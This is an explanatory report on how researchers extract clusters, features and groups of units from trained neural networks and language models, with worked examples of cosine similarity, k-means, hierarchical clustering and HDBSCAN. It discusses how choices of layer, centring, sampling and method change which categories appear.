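# Extracting stable categories from trained neural networks and showing them in graphs and scatter plots

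## Trained networks and the categories people look for in them

A deep neural network is a program that learns a task from examples. Its designers choose its overall shape and a training procedure, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Nobody specifies what the network should compute along the way, so researchers have to look inside the trained network to find out. They usually look for recurring structure: groups of inputs that the network treats alike, properties of the input that leave a consistent trace inside it, or parts of the network that work together. This report calls any of these a category. Researchers draw the categories they find as scatter plots, trees and network diagrams, and their arguments often depend heavily on these drawings. However, most methods for finding categories will return some from any data, just as a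 program that sorts points into ten groups will do so even when the points are random.

### Layers, units and activations

A network computes in stages, or layers. Each layer consists of units (many authors say neurons), and each unit produces one number. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, write the rule for unit *j* roughly as follows:

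$$z_j = b_j + \sum_k w_{jk}\, a_k, \qquad a_j = \max(0, z_j)$$

The unit multiplies each number *a* from the previous layer by a weight *w*, adds the products and a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function. The function here is the rectifier, or ReLU, though others are possible. It turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

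If a hidden layer has three units and they produce 2, 1 and 2 for a photo, the list (2, 1, 2) is the layer's activation for that photo. The list is also a point in a three-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space, and every other photo has a point there too. A layer of 1,000 units has a 1,000-dimensional space, which nobody can picture, but distances and angles are calculated the same way. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the layer produces one activation per token.

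To say that two inputs look alike to a layer, one needs a measure of closeness. Straight-line distance is one. Another is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activations, which ignores how long they are:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine of two activations is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If one photo gives the activation (2, 1, 2) and a second gives (1, 2, 2), their cosine is (2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2) / (3×3) = 8/9, or about 0.89. A third photo gives (4, 2, 4), which is double the first activation, so its cosine with the first is exactly 1. Straight-line distance gives the opposite ranking, since the second photo is about 1.4 away from the first and the third is 3 away. The choice of measure therefore affects which photo is the nearest neighbour even before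 clustering begins.

Recording and analysing activations is a post hoc method, meaning that it is applied after training and doesn't change how the network is built or trained. The alternative is to build a model that people can interpret from the start. Bíla and Farkaš, in *In Search of Meaning*, describe one example, the concept bottleneck model, in which designers insert a layer and train its units to correspond to named concepts. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that interpretable models are the right choice where decisions matter, and that explaining opaque models afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. This is a serious argument about which models to build, but it doesn't help someone who has to examine an existing network.

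Training also involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the examples usually arrive in a shuffled order. A seed is a number that fixes these random choices, so changing it produces a new network from the same recipe, while reusing it reproduces the run. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of language models, which made ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found language modelling largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. Networks that behave similarly may still have units that don't correspond. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change what the network computes, so there is no particular reason for unit 7 in one run to resemble unit 7 in another. Many extraction methods also make random choices, so an analysis can depend on the method's seed as well as the network's.

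### Clusters, features and groups of units

People use "category" to mean a cluster, a feature, or a group of units. A cluster is a set of inputs whose activations lie close together, and in ordinary clustering each input belongs to exactly one cluster. A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers interpret as representing one property of the input, and several features can be present in the same activation. A group of units is a set of parts of the network rather than a set of inputs.

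A photo of a red car shows why clusters and features yield different categories. Suppose, for simplicity, that a layer's three units track "car", "red" and "apple", in that order. The table gives the layer's activations for four photos in two imaginary networks, one where redness has a strength of 2 and one where it has a strength of 5.

| Photo | Weak red | Strong red |
|---|---|---|
| Red car | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 5, 0) |
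| Blue car | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Red apple | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 5, 3) |
| Green apple | (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |

When the objects are divided into two clusters, the red car's cluster depends on which property is stronger. With weak red, the red car is 2 away from the blue car and 4.2 away from the red apple, so the objects split into cars and apples. With strong red, the blue car is 5 away and the red apple is still 4.2 away, so the objects split by colour. Neither clustering is wrong. A list of features is the same in both networks, because "car" and "red" are active in each and only their strengths differ. Fewer features than clusters are also needed, since ten kinds of object in ten colours make a hundred combinations to cluster, but twenty features cover them.

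The feature view assumes that activations are additive. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present at strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation should be roughly x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linear representation hypothesis and treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. It lists counterexamples and uses a wider definition of a feature, which admits curved structures as well as straight directions. The definition also requires that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour.

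A property can be readable from a network without being one of the network's features. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, imagines a network with a separate unit for every combination of shape and colour, such as red circles or red squares. A simple linear test for "red" would succeed on this network by adding up all the red units. Olah doubts that the network has a "red" feature, and that seems right, because the network itself may never add those units together.

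Clusters need not match anything a person would name. Bíla and Farkaš trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, chose four visual concepts that people recognise in the digits, and used a clustering algorithm to find groups in each layer. They then trained separate classifiers to tell members of each concept or cluster from non-members. In a three-layer network, these classifiers did better on the clusters than on the human concepts. This is to be expected, because the clustering algorithm groups neighbouring points, while the examples of a human concept may be scattered across the space.

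Rauber and colleagues treat the relations between inputs and the relations between units as two separate tasks, each with its own pictures. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues on the image classifier InceptionV1, describes a well-studied group of units that detect curves, each at a different orientation. As an image of a curve is rotated, one unit gradually stops responding while the next starts, and together the units cover the full circle of orientations.

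### Why a single unit is often a poor category

The curve detectors are easy to categorise, but another unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite this unit show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, all clearly recognisable, which suggests that the unit isn't detecting some subtle feature they share. Such a unit is called polysemantic. *Zoom In* also traces how this mixing arises. One layer of the network has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car signal over several units that seem mainly to detect dogs.

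The usual explanation is superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has units because the features share units and rarely occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced this effect in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were often active at once, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

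In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.31, and the remaining pairs are 144 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.81. If one feature is active at strength 1, the reading along each neighbouring direction is 0.31, even though those features are absent, and the reading along each of the other two is −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative readings and a small threshold removes the 0.31s, leaving only the active feature. But if two features that are not neighbours are active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along the direction of the feature between them, and the activation is identical to the one that third feature would produce alone at strength 0.62. The scheme therefore works only if such pairs are rarely active together. Large layers have far more room for features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially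 with the number of dimensions.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic units can arise even when a layer has enough units for all its features. Extraction results do not settle the question. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) recounts that in *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features. But researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so this figure is not a count of the features the layer holds.

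In practice, single units tend to be harder to interpret than features from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rebuilds activations from a few active features at a time. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a pilot comparison of 100 random units and 100 random features. An automated evaluator examined images generated for each, and the success rate was 28% for units and 74% for features.

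Much depends, however, on where the units sit in the network. Elhage and colleagues note that applying an invertible linear transformation to a word embedding (the vector that stands for a word) and undoing it in the weights that follow gives a model that behaves identically, though every coordinate now means something different. Individual units in such a layer therefore have no special status. A layer that applies a ReLU or similar function to each unit separately doesn't allow this, so its features are somewhat more likely to line up with units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They compared units inside the model's feed-forward blocks, just after the non-linear step, with the outputs of the same blocks one linear map later. The sets of units needed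 to account for the behaviour were about a hundred times smaller inside the blocks. With a better method for scoring units, some 200 were enough, which is about as compact as using sparse autoencoder features. The claim that units are uninterpretable is therefore too strong, and some of the evidence for it came from looking in the wrong place in the network.

### Elman's tree

Researchers were extracting categories from hidden activations before deep learning. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) ran cluster analyses on the hidden layer of a network that predicted strings from an artificial grammar. The best-known early example, by the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman, has most of the difficulties that later work has faced.

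Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained a network to predict the next word in a stream of simple sentences. It had 31 input units, 150 hidden units, 31 output units and 150 context units, which gave it a memory by feeding the previous hidden activation back in. A generator used a vocabulary of 29 words to produce 10,000 sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate". Elman trained the network on six passes through the resulting 27,354 words, with no breaks between sentences. Each word had its own input unit, so the input vectors for any two different words had a cosine of 0 and nothing in them marked "cat" as a noun. The trained network predicted well, and its outputs had an average cosine of 0.916 with the true frequencies of the possible next words.

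Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through the network again, saved the hidden activations for every word, and averaged them over all occurrences of each word. This produced 29 vectors, one per word, of 150 numbers each. He arranged them in a tree using hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest items first and then joins the resulting groups. The tree's two main branches were verbs and nouns. The nouns split into animate and inanimate. The animate nouns split into humans and animals, and the inanimate nouns included branches for foods and breakable things.

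A footnote in Elman's paper gives a reason to distrust this tree. Tony Plate had warned that the hidden activation depends heavily on the preceding words, and that words of one class follow similar words. Their averages will therefore resemble each other, and this could happen "even without learning". Elman responded by clustering all the individual activations, and reported that no occurrence of a word landed in another word's branch. This shows that the averages did not hide a mixture of different words' activations, but not that training produced the larger classes. An untrained network of the same design would have been the natural comparison. Elman also fed the frozen network a new word, "zog", wherever "man" had stood, and "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree. This doesn't settle the question either, because "zog" had the same neighbours as "man" and the effect Plate described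 could produce the same result.

Even an untrained network can appear to group its inputs by class. Rauber and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of a digit classifier in two dimensions before training, and on average 83.78% of each point's six nearest neighbours belonged to its own class. The figure for a plot of the raw pixels was 89.12%. Training greatly improved the separation, but anyone who saw only the plot from before training could easily have credited the network with class structure already present in the images.

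Chater and Conkey (1992), in *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, repeated Elman's study with the same numbers of words and hidden units. Their network predicted less accurately than his, and when they averaged by the current word, as Elman had, nouns and verbs separated poorly. Averaging by the word the network was about to predict gave much better clusters. They also clustered the words without the network, using how often each other word follows them, and got a tree very similar to the one from their network's current-word averages. They interpreted this as a sign that the hidden layer had learned the statistics of the text. Learning those statistics is a real achievement for the network, but a tree of this kind may describe the text as much as the network.

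Elman's tree illustrates four questions to ask about any extracted category. The first is whether the category returns when someone repeats the work with another seed or other data. Chater and Conkey's attempt suggests that it does so only partly, and that the choice of averaging matters. The second is whether the network uses the category. Elman observed the activations without altering them, so the tree cannot show whether the noun–verb difference drives the predictions. The third is whether the category's name is right. Elman called one branch "large animals", but the network had no information about size; the verbs that came after "monster", "lion" and "dragon" set them apart. The fourth is whether the picture shows the category faithfully. A tree shows nested groups whether or not the data are nested, and the 29 leaves in this one represent more than 27,000 points.

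## Choosing what to record from the network

Chater and Conkey's clusters changed with the way they averaged the hidden activations. An extraction method works only on the numbers that someone chose to save, so this choice settles which categories it can find at all. The main options are these:

| Record | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer | All the numbers the layer produces for one input or token | Whether later layers use them |
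| Relevance maps | How much each part of one input contributed to a chosen output | Which property of that part mattered |
| Embedded top examples | What the inputs that most excite one unit have in common, according to a second model | The unit's weaker responses and its effect on the output |
| Co-activation counts | How often two units or features are active together | Why they are active together |

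Categories found in one kind of record may not appear in another. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) clusters tokens by susceptibilities, which measure how parts of a language model respond to small shifts in the data, and compares the clusters with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, which come from activations. Of 510 clusters, 259 had a matching feature, defined as one active on at least 80% of the cluster's tokens. A feature active on nearly every token would also pass this test, so the real overlap may be smaller.

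### Relevance maps and the horse classifier

A relevance map gives each pixel of an image a share of the network's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, one way of computing such a map, starts from the output and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is what unit *i* contributed to unit *j*. If a unit with relevance 6 received 2 from one unit and 1 from another, those two units get relevances of 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the output.

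In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues clustered these maps to see how image classifiers reach their decisions, a procedure they called spectral relevance analysis. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.) They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector model, an older design that works from hand-made image descriptors. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photos. The two were almost equally good at recognizing horses, with average precision of 81.6% and 80.5%, so their scores did not show that they worked differently.

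The researchers computed a relevance map for each horse image, summed the relevance over a 20×20 grid, linked each map to its nearest neighbours and clustered the resulting graph. The Fisher vector model's maps fell into four groups. The relevance lay on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition in another, and on a copyright tag near the bottom of the picture in the remaining two, one of portrait images and one of landscape images. About a fifth of the horse images carried such a tag, which nobody had noticed in the years the dataset served as a benchmark. The model no longer recognised a horse after the researchers edited the tag out of the picture, and it classified a sports car as a horse after they pasted the tag onto the car's picture. Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output.

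Clustering the same photos by their pixels gave a single group, as did clustering the deep network's relevance maps. The tag covers so few pixels that it has little effect on the distance between two photos. It stands out only in a record of what the Fisher vector model relied on.

The deep network's flaw is better evidence for the clustering step than the tag, which people had already found by looking through individual maps. The network's input had to be square, so the researchers had padded the photos by repeating their border pixels. For aeroplanes, this mostly produced plain blue strips. The clustering showed that the network was using these strips to recognise aeroplanes, which manual inspection of the maps for all 20 classes had missed. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

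A relevance map shows where the evidence lies, but a person still has to look at the photos to see what is there. Position also affects the grouping more than it should. The tag produced two groups, presumably because the same corner looks different once portrait and landscape maps are resized to one grid. It seems more natural to say that the model had a single strategy for tags.

### SemanticLens and its second model

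Relevance maps describe inputs. To describe units instead, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect the images that excite each unit most and crop out the parts that contributed little. They pass the crops to a second model, such as Mobile-CLIP, which places images and matching captions close together in one space. The average of the resulting vectors stands for the unit:

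$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} F(x)$$

where *E*ₖ is the set of crops for unit *k* and *F* is the second model. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, 30 crops per unit were enough for the average to settle.

Since the second model also embeds text, a researcher can type a word and rank all the units by their cosine similarity to it. In an ImageNet classifier, a search for "person" found one unit for hijabs and one for dark skin, and a search for "watermark" found units for text laid over images. The method can also label units from a list of words and group the units that share a label. This showed that more than a hundred units were related to dogs.

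This all depends on which images the second model represents as similar. Dreyer and colleagues found no unit for Angus or Hereford cattle and treat this as a gap in what the classifier has learned. There may be such a gap, but the search would also find nothing if Mobile-CLIP did not distinguish Angus from other cattle, or if the classifier spread the breed over several units. The problem is worse for specialised images, which is presumably why the second models in the paper include one made for skin lesions. Averaging also misrepresents units that respond to unrelated things. The unit in *Zoom In* that responds to cat faces and car fronts would get a vector between the two and close to neither. To detect such units, the researchers split each unit's crops into two clusters and measure how different the clusters are.

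Units with similar meanings may also have different functions in the network. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish. The second model represents them similarly, but a classifier may need to distinguish them. They therefore add relevance scores, which estimate how much each unit contributes to a prediction. For the class "ox", some of the units with high scores matched no label on the list. Their top images showed palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, which often appear with oxen in the photos. The researchers then generated images of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, with no ox, and the classifier ranked "ox" among its top five predictions for more than half of them.

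### Units and features that are active together

Counting co-activations doesn't require a second model. *On the Evolution of Neuron Communities in a Deep Learning Architecture* (2021) links units that are active together and finds that the units most active for a class often form a community, with more links inside the group than to units outside it. More recent work usually counts SAE features, and the result depends on the length of input within which two features must both be active to count as co-active.

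In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ran 50,000 documents through the language model Gemma-2-2B and recorded when some 16,000 features from one layer were active. They counted two features as occurring together if both were active somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. When they divided the features into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Dividing them into three separated the prose group into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers. These groups correspond to kinds of document, as one would expect from such long blocks. Li and colleagues tried five ways of turning the counts into similarities. All five produced the code and mathematics group, but other boundaries differed between methods.

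In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared feature activations token by token within single prompts, such as one asking for the capital of China. They linked features in adjacent layers if their activations had a correlation above 0.9, then dropped any feature active on more than 1% of the tokens in a large corpus. This gave small groups of features for particular countries and for relations such as "capital city". The 0.9 threshold is a weaker requirement than it sounds, because two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1. The stronger evidence is that switching off one country's group and turning up another's produced the second country's answer 96% of the time. For a task on verbs, the same procedure worked 48% of the time.

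### Which layer and which tokens

The early layers of a language model mostly represent the input tokens, and the late layers prepare the output. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports that features' links to input tokens are strong in early layers and weaken with depth, while their links to output tokens start near zero and grow. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar progression among features that are active very often. These features are structural in the early layers, semantic in the middle layers and output-related in the last layers.

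People looking for concepts therefore tend to choose a middle layer. *Less is Enough* (2026) chose layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An SAE reconstructed that layer's activations with less error than layer 8's, and its features did better on downstream tasks than those from layer 24, with a gap of 3.46% on detecting toxic text. Task performance is the better reason for choosing a layer, because low reconstruction error shows only that the layer is easy to compress.

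A chat transcript can contain thousands of tokens, and an ordinary SAE returns a list of active features for each token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes a simple alternative, which is to average the activations over each turn of the conversation and train the SAE on the averages. In one transcript, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant wrongly answers 95. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's most active feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

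Averaging over a turn favours features that persist. A feature with strength 10 on one token of a 200-token turn adds only 0.05 to the average, while a feature with a steady strength of 1 adds 1. Anthropic's reported tests fit this. A language model judge picked the right turn from a set of ten 74% of the time using turn-averaged features, and 95% of the time using per-token features, which often preserve exact phrases. But the judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a full description of the turn 77% of the time. The full paper, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), reports training on 1.58 million averages, compared with 266 million tokens for a per-token SAE. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) takes a middle course, using SAEs that work on chunks of text.

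### Centring and scaling

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first mostly tracks a word's position in the text, and the second separates nouns from verbs. Four words have the activations cat (100, 1), dog (160, 1), run (120, 3) and eat (180, 3). Centring subtracts the average activation, (140, 2), from each. Scaling then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which is 31.6 for the first and 1 for the second.

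| | cat and dog | cat and run |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, raw or centred | 60 | 20.1 |
| Distance, centred and scaled | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Cosine, raw | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| Cosine, centred | −0.997 | 0.997 |
| Cosine, centred and scaled | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Scaling changes the nearest neighbour of "cat" from "run" to "dog". Before scaling, the difference between nouns and verbs contributes almost nothing to any distance. Centring alone prevents every pair from having a high cosine similarity, but the first coordinate still dominates.

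In real language models, a single coordinate can dominate the cosine similarity between activations. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that one of the 768 coordinates in a layer of XLNet supplied 99.6% of the average cosine between random tokens. In one layer of BERT, removing one coordinate changed the cosines so much that the new ones explained less than 5% of the variance in the old. These coordinates did not have a similarly dominant effect on the models' predictions. Activation sizes vary widely among newer models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

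Centring is largely uncontroversial. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that in GPT-2, the centre of the words' average activations moves from 35 to 379 units away from the origin over the layers. By the last layer, a typical word's average is only about 0.3 times as far from that centre as the centre is from the origin. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that centring reduced the mean cosine between cluster centres from 0.36 in a language model and 0.30 in a vision model to about zero in both.

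The drop to zero results from centring, not from anything particular to either model. Centred vectors add up to zero, and *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if *K* of them have equal lengths, their mean cosine is exactly −1/(*K*−1), however they are arranged. For a thousand vectors that is −0.001. The figures before centring show a real offset, but those after it give almost no information about how the centres are arranged.

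Scaling is more contentious. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend it, and found that it brought cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. Brzozowski and Chung object that the coordinate axes of a language model's residual stream (the running vector that each layer adds to) are arbitrary, so dividing each coordinate by its own spread imposes a structure that the model doesn't have. The objection is right in principle, for the reason Elhage and colleagues gave about word embeddings. But if the axes were also arbitrary in practice, it would be odd for so much of the cosine to come from single coordinates. It is sensible to centre the data, run the analysis with and without scaling, and distrust any category that appears in only one version.

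### Which inputs to run through the network

A category can only appear if the sampled inputs contain it, and the sample has a large effect on which features are found. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* trained SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small using different collections of text, and counted a feature as shared if the other SAE had one pointing in nearly the same direction. SAEs trained on TinyStories, a set of synthetic stories, and on the web collection RedPajama shared 6% of their features. Those trained on RedPajama and on the Pile, another broad collection, shared 29%. When only the seed changed, the figure was about 55% at the same dictionary size. These figures come from one small model and may all be too high, because several features could match the same partner, but the choice of text still mattered more than the seed.

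The amount of text matters as well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features closely matched those from the large run after 5 million tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. The small runs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as the large one, so good reconstruction does not show that the sample was large enough for the features to stabilize.

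Ghosh and colleagues also compared random sampling with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens, the second method raised the average length of the sampled activations by 29%. The resulting SAEs were worse at reconstruction, but in 79% of comparisons their features scored better when a language model tried to describe them. Random sampling is therefore the better choice for finding categories that reflect what the network usually does, even if the features are harder to name. Before sampling with either method, the researchers removed the marker that opens each text and any activation more than ten times the reference length. A description of the sample should mention such exclusions. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) explores another option, which is to use text generated by the model itself.

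## Grouping inputs and units by clustering

With the activations saved, the simplest way to look for categories is to group the ones that lie close together. Most such work on neural networks uses one of three methods:

| Method | Kind of group it looks for | What the user sets | Points that fit nowhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | Compact, roughly round groups | The number of groups | Go to the nearest group |
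| Hierarchical clustering | Depends on how it measures the distance between groups | That measure, and where to cut the tree | Usually end up in a group, sometimes a group of one |
| HDBSCAN | Dense regions of any shape with sparser space between them | The smallest allowed group, and the number of neighbours used to judge density | Stay unassigned, as noise |

### k-means on six points

In k-means, the user picks a number of groups, *k*, and the algorithm places *k* centres among the points. It then repeats two steps: it assigns each point to the nearest centre, and it moves each centre to the average of its points. It stops when no point changes groups. The aim is to minimise the sum of squared distances between the points and their centres, often called the error:

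$$\text{SSE} = \sum_{x}\min_{c}\lVert x-c\rVert^2$$

Suppose the points are A (0, 0), B (0, 2), C (3, 1), D (7, 0), E (7, 2) and F (10, 1), *k* is 2, and the centres start at A and C.

| Pass | Group 1 | Group 2 | New centres | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | C, D, E, F | (0, 1) and (6.75, 1) | 28.75 |
| 2 | A, B, C | D, E, F | (1, 1) and (8, 1) | 16 |
| 3 | A, B, C | D, E, F | No change | 16 |

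C switches groups in the second pass because it is 3 away from the first centre and 3.75 away from the second. Schubert (2022) points out in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that neither step can increase the error, so the algorithm always stops, though not necessarily at the best grouping. The result depends on the starting centres, so people usually run k-means with several seeds and keep the run with the lowest error.

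K-means minimizes an error that treats all directions alike, so it handles elongated or irregular groups badly and may cut one long group into several pieces, as scikit-learn's *Clustering* guide warns. The guide also notes that straight-line distances become inflated in spaces with very many dimensions, and suggests reducing the number of dimensions before clustering.

### Trees and dense regions

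Hierarchical clustering, the method behind Elman's tree, merges the two closest groups at each step, so it needs a rule for the distance between groups. Average linkage takes the mean distance over all pairs of points from the two groups, and single linkage uses only the closest pair. Ward's method merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the k-means error. On the six points, A merges with B and D with E at a distance of 2, and then C and F join their neighbours at 3.2. The two groups of three merge at 7.1 under average linkage but at 4.1 under single linkage. Single linkage can follow a curved group, but a few stray points in a gap may link two groups that should stay separate.

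To get a list of groups, the user has to cut the tree, and can cut different branches at different heights. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) does this after clustering concepts in a language model with average linkage, and leaves some concepts unassigned.

The main practical obstacle to hierarchical clustering is the number of pairs, since 200,000 tokens make 20 billion of them. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared it with k-means on activations from the language model Qwen2.5-3B. Hierarchical clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, needed 229 GB of memory for 200,000, and failed on larger samples. k-means took about seven minutes for 500,000 tokens, though running on a graphics processor gave it an advantage. They also removed each cluster's average direction from the activation behind a prediction and measured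 how much the model's confidence changed. Hierarchical clusters had 1.6 to 2.6 times the effect of k-means clusters on Llama-2-7B, but the two methods were close on Qwen and an older model, RoBERTa. k-means is the sensible default for large samples.

Hierarchical clustering is often run on a sample of the data to reduce computation. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) drops words that occur fewer than five times, keeps at most 20 occurrences of each remaining word, and uses Ward's method to form 400 clusters. Under this rule a very common word has no more weight than one that occurs 20 times, so cluster sizes are a poor measure of how often each category occurs in the model's input. Sampling too densely causes a different problem. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) clusters 24,000 activations from a robot-control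 model, taken only ten frames apart within each episode, so some of them must be close together simply because almost nothing happened between samples.

HDBSCAN also builds a tree, but adjusts the distances first so that points in sparse regions join late. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, define a point's core distance, κ, as the distance to its *m*th nearest neighbour, where the user sets *m*. The adjusted distance between two points is the largest of three numbers:

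$$d'(x,y) = \max\{\kappa(x),\ \kappa(y),\ d(x,y)\}$$

If a stray point G is added to the six points at (5, 9) and *m* is 2, each original point has a core distance of 3.2 and G has one of 8.2. HDBSCAN therefore treats G as at least 8.2 away from every other point, and G joins the tree last. If the smallest allowed group is three, HDBSCAN treats G as a point that dropped out, not as a group. It returns the two groups of three and marks G as noise, provided the user has not allowed the whole data set to count as one cluster. k-means puts G with D, E and F, which moves their centre from (8, 1) to (7.25, 3).

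With real data the tree offers many possible groups, some inside others. HDBSCAN gives each a score:

$$\sigma(C) = \sum_{x \in C}\left(\lambda_{\max}(x) - \lambda_{\min}(x)\right)$$

Here λ is 1 divided by the adjusted distance, and the two values mark where point *x* enters group *C* and where it leaves. A group scores highly if many points stay in it over a wide range of densities, and the algorithm picks the non-overlapping groups with the highest total score. McInnes and Healy call this score "stability", but it comes from a single run and does not show that the group would reappear in another.

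A clustering method that discards most of the data as noise can easily return tidy groups, so the share of noise matters as much as the clusters. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) applies HDBSCAN to language-model activations with a minimum group size of 50 and measures coverage, the share of tokens assigned to a cluster. Every analysis that uses HDBSCAN should report coverage.

### Choosing the number of groups

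k-means returns as many groups as the user asks for. Asked for three groups of the original six points, it can split off F, and the error falls from 16 to 10. Asked for six, it reaches an error of zero. The error therefore cannot show how many groups there are. The popular elbow method plots it against *k* and looks for the bend where the curve flattens, but structureless data produce a bend too. If points are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line into two equal pieces reduces the error to a quarter, three pieces reduce it to a ninth and four to a sixteenth. Schubert tried eight versions of the elbow rule on uniformly scattered points, and all of them found several clusters.

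A better-founded measure is the silhouette score, which Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced. For each point, *a* is the average distance to the other members of its group, and *b* is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group:

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

C is 3.16 away from both A and B, so *a* is 3.16. Its distances to D, E and F are 4.12, 4.12 and 7, so *b* is 5.08. C's score is therefore (5.08 − 3.16) / 5.08, or 0.38. A, which is farther from the other group, scores 0.68. A score near 1 means that a point sits well inside its group. A score near 0 means that it lies between two groups, and a negative score means that it is closer to another group than to its own. Users typically try several values of *k* and keep the one with the highest average score.

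The silhouette score needs a second cluster for comparison, so it can never indicate that there is only one. In Schubert's tests, it gave four clusters for the uniform points and three for a single bell-shaped cloud. A corrected version of the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra clusters, gave the right answer of one in both cases. The gap statistic compares the error with the error on simulated random data, but it also failed on the uniform points when Schubert allowed up to 25 clusters.

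Sound clustering methods can give very different numbers of clusters on the same real data. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a claim that language models' metaphors about time fall into two clusters. They used an embedding model to turn 2,150 responses from the original researchers into vectors. A mixture model, which fits a set of overlapping clouds, gave 42 clusters when BIC was used to select the number. HDBSCAN found five and left 10.7% of the responses as noise, and a graph-based method suggested four. The evidence against two clusters is fairly good, since the methods rejected that number at all but deliberately coarse settings, but there is no comparable agreement on any other number. A claim about the exact number of categories in a network deserves little trust unless it holds across methods and settings.

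### Clustering what an image classifier responds to

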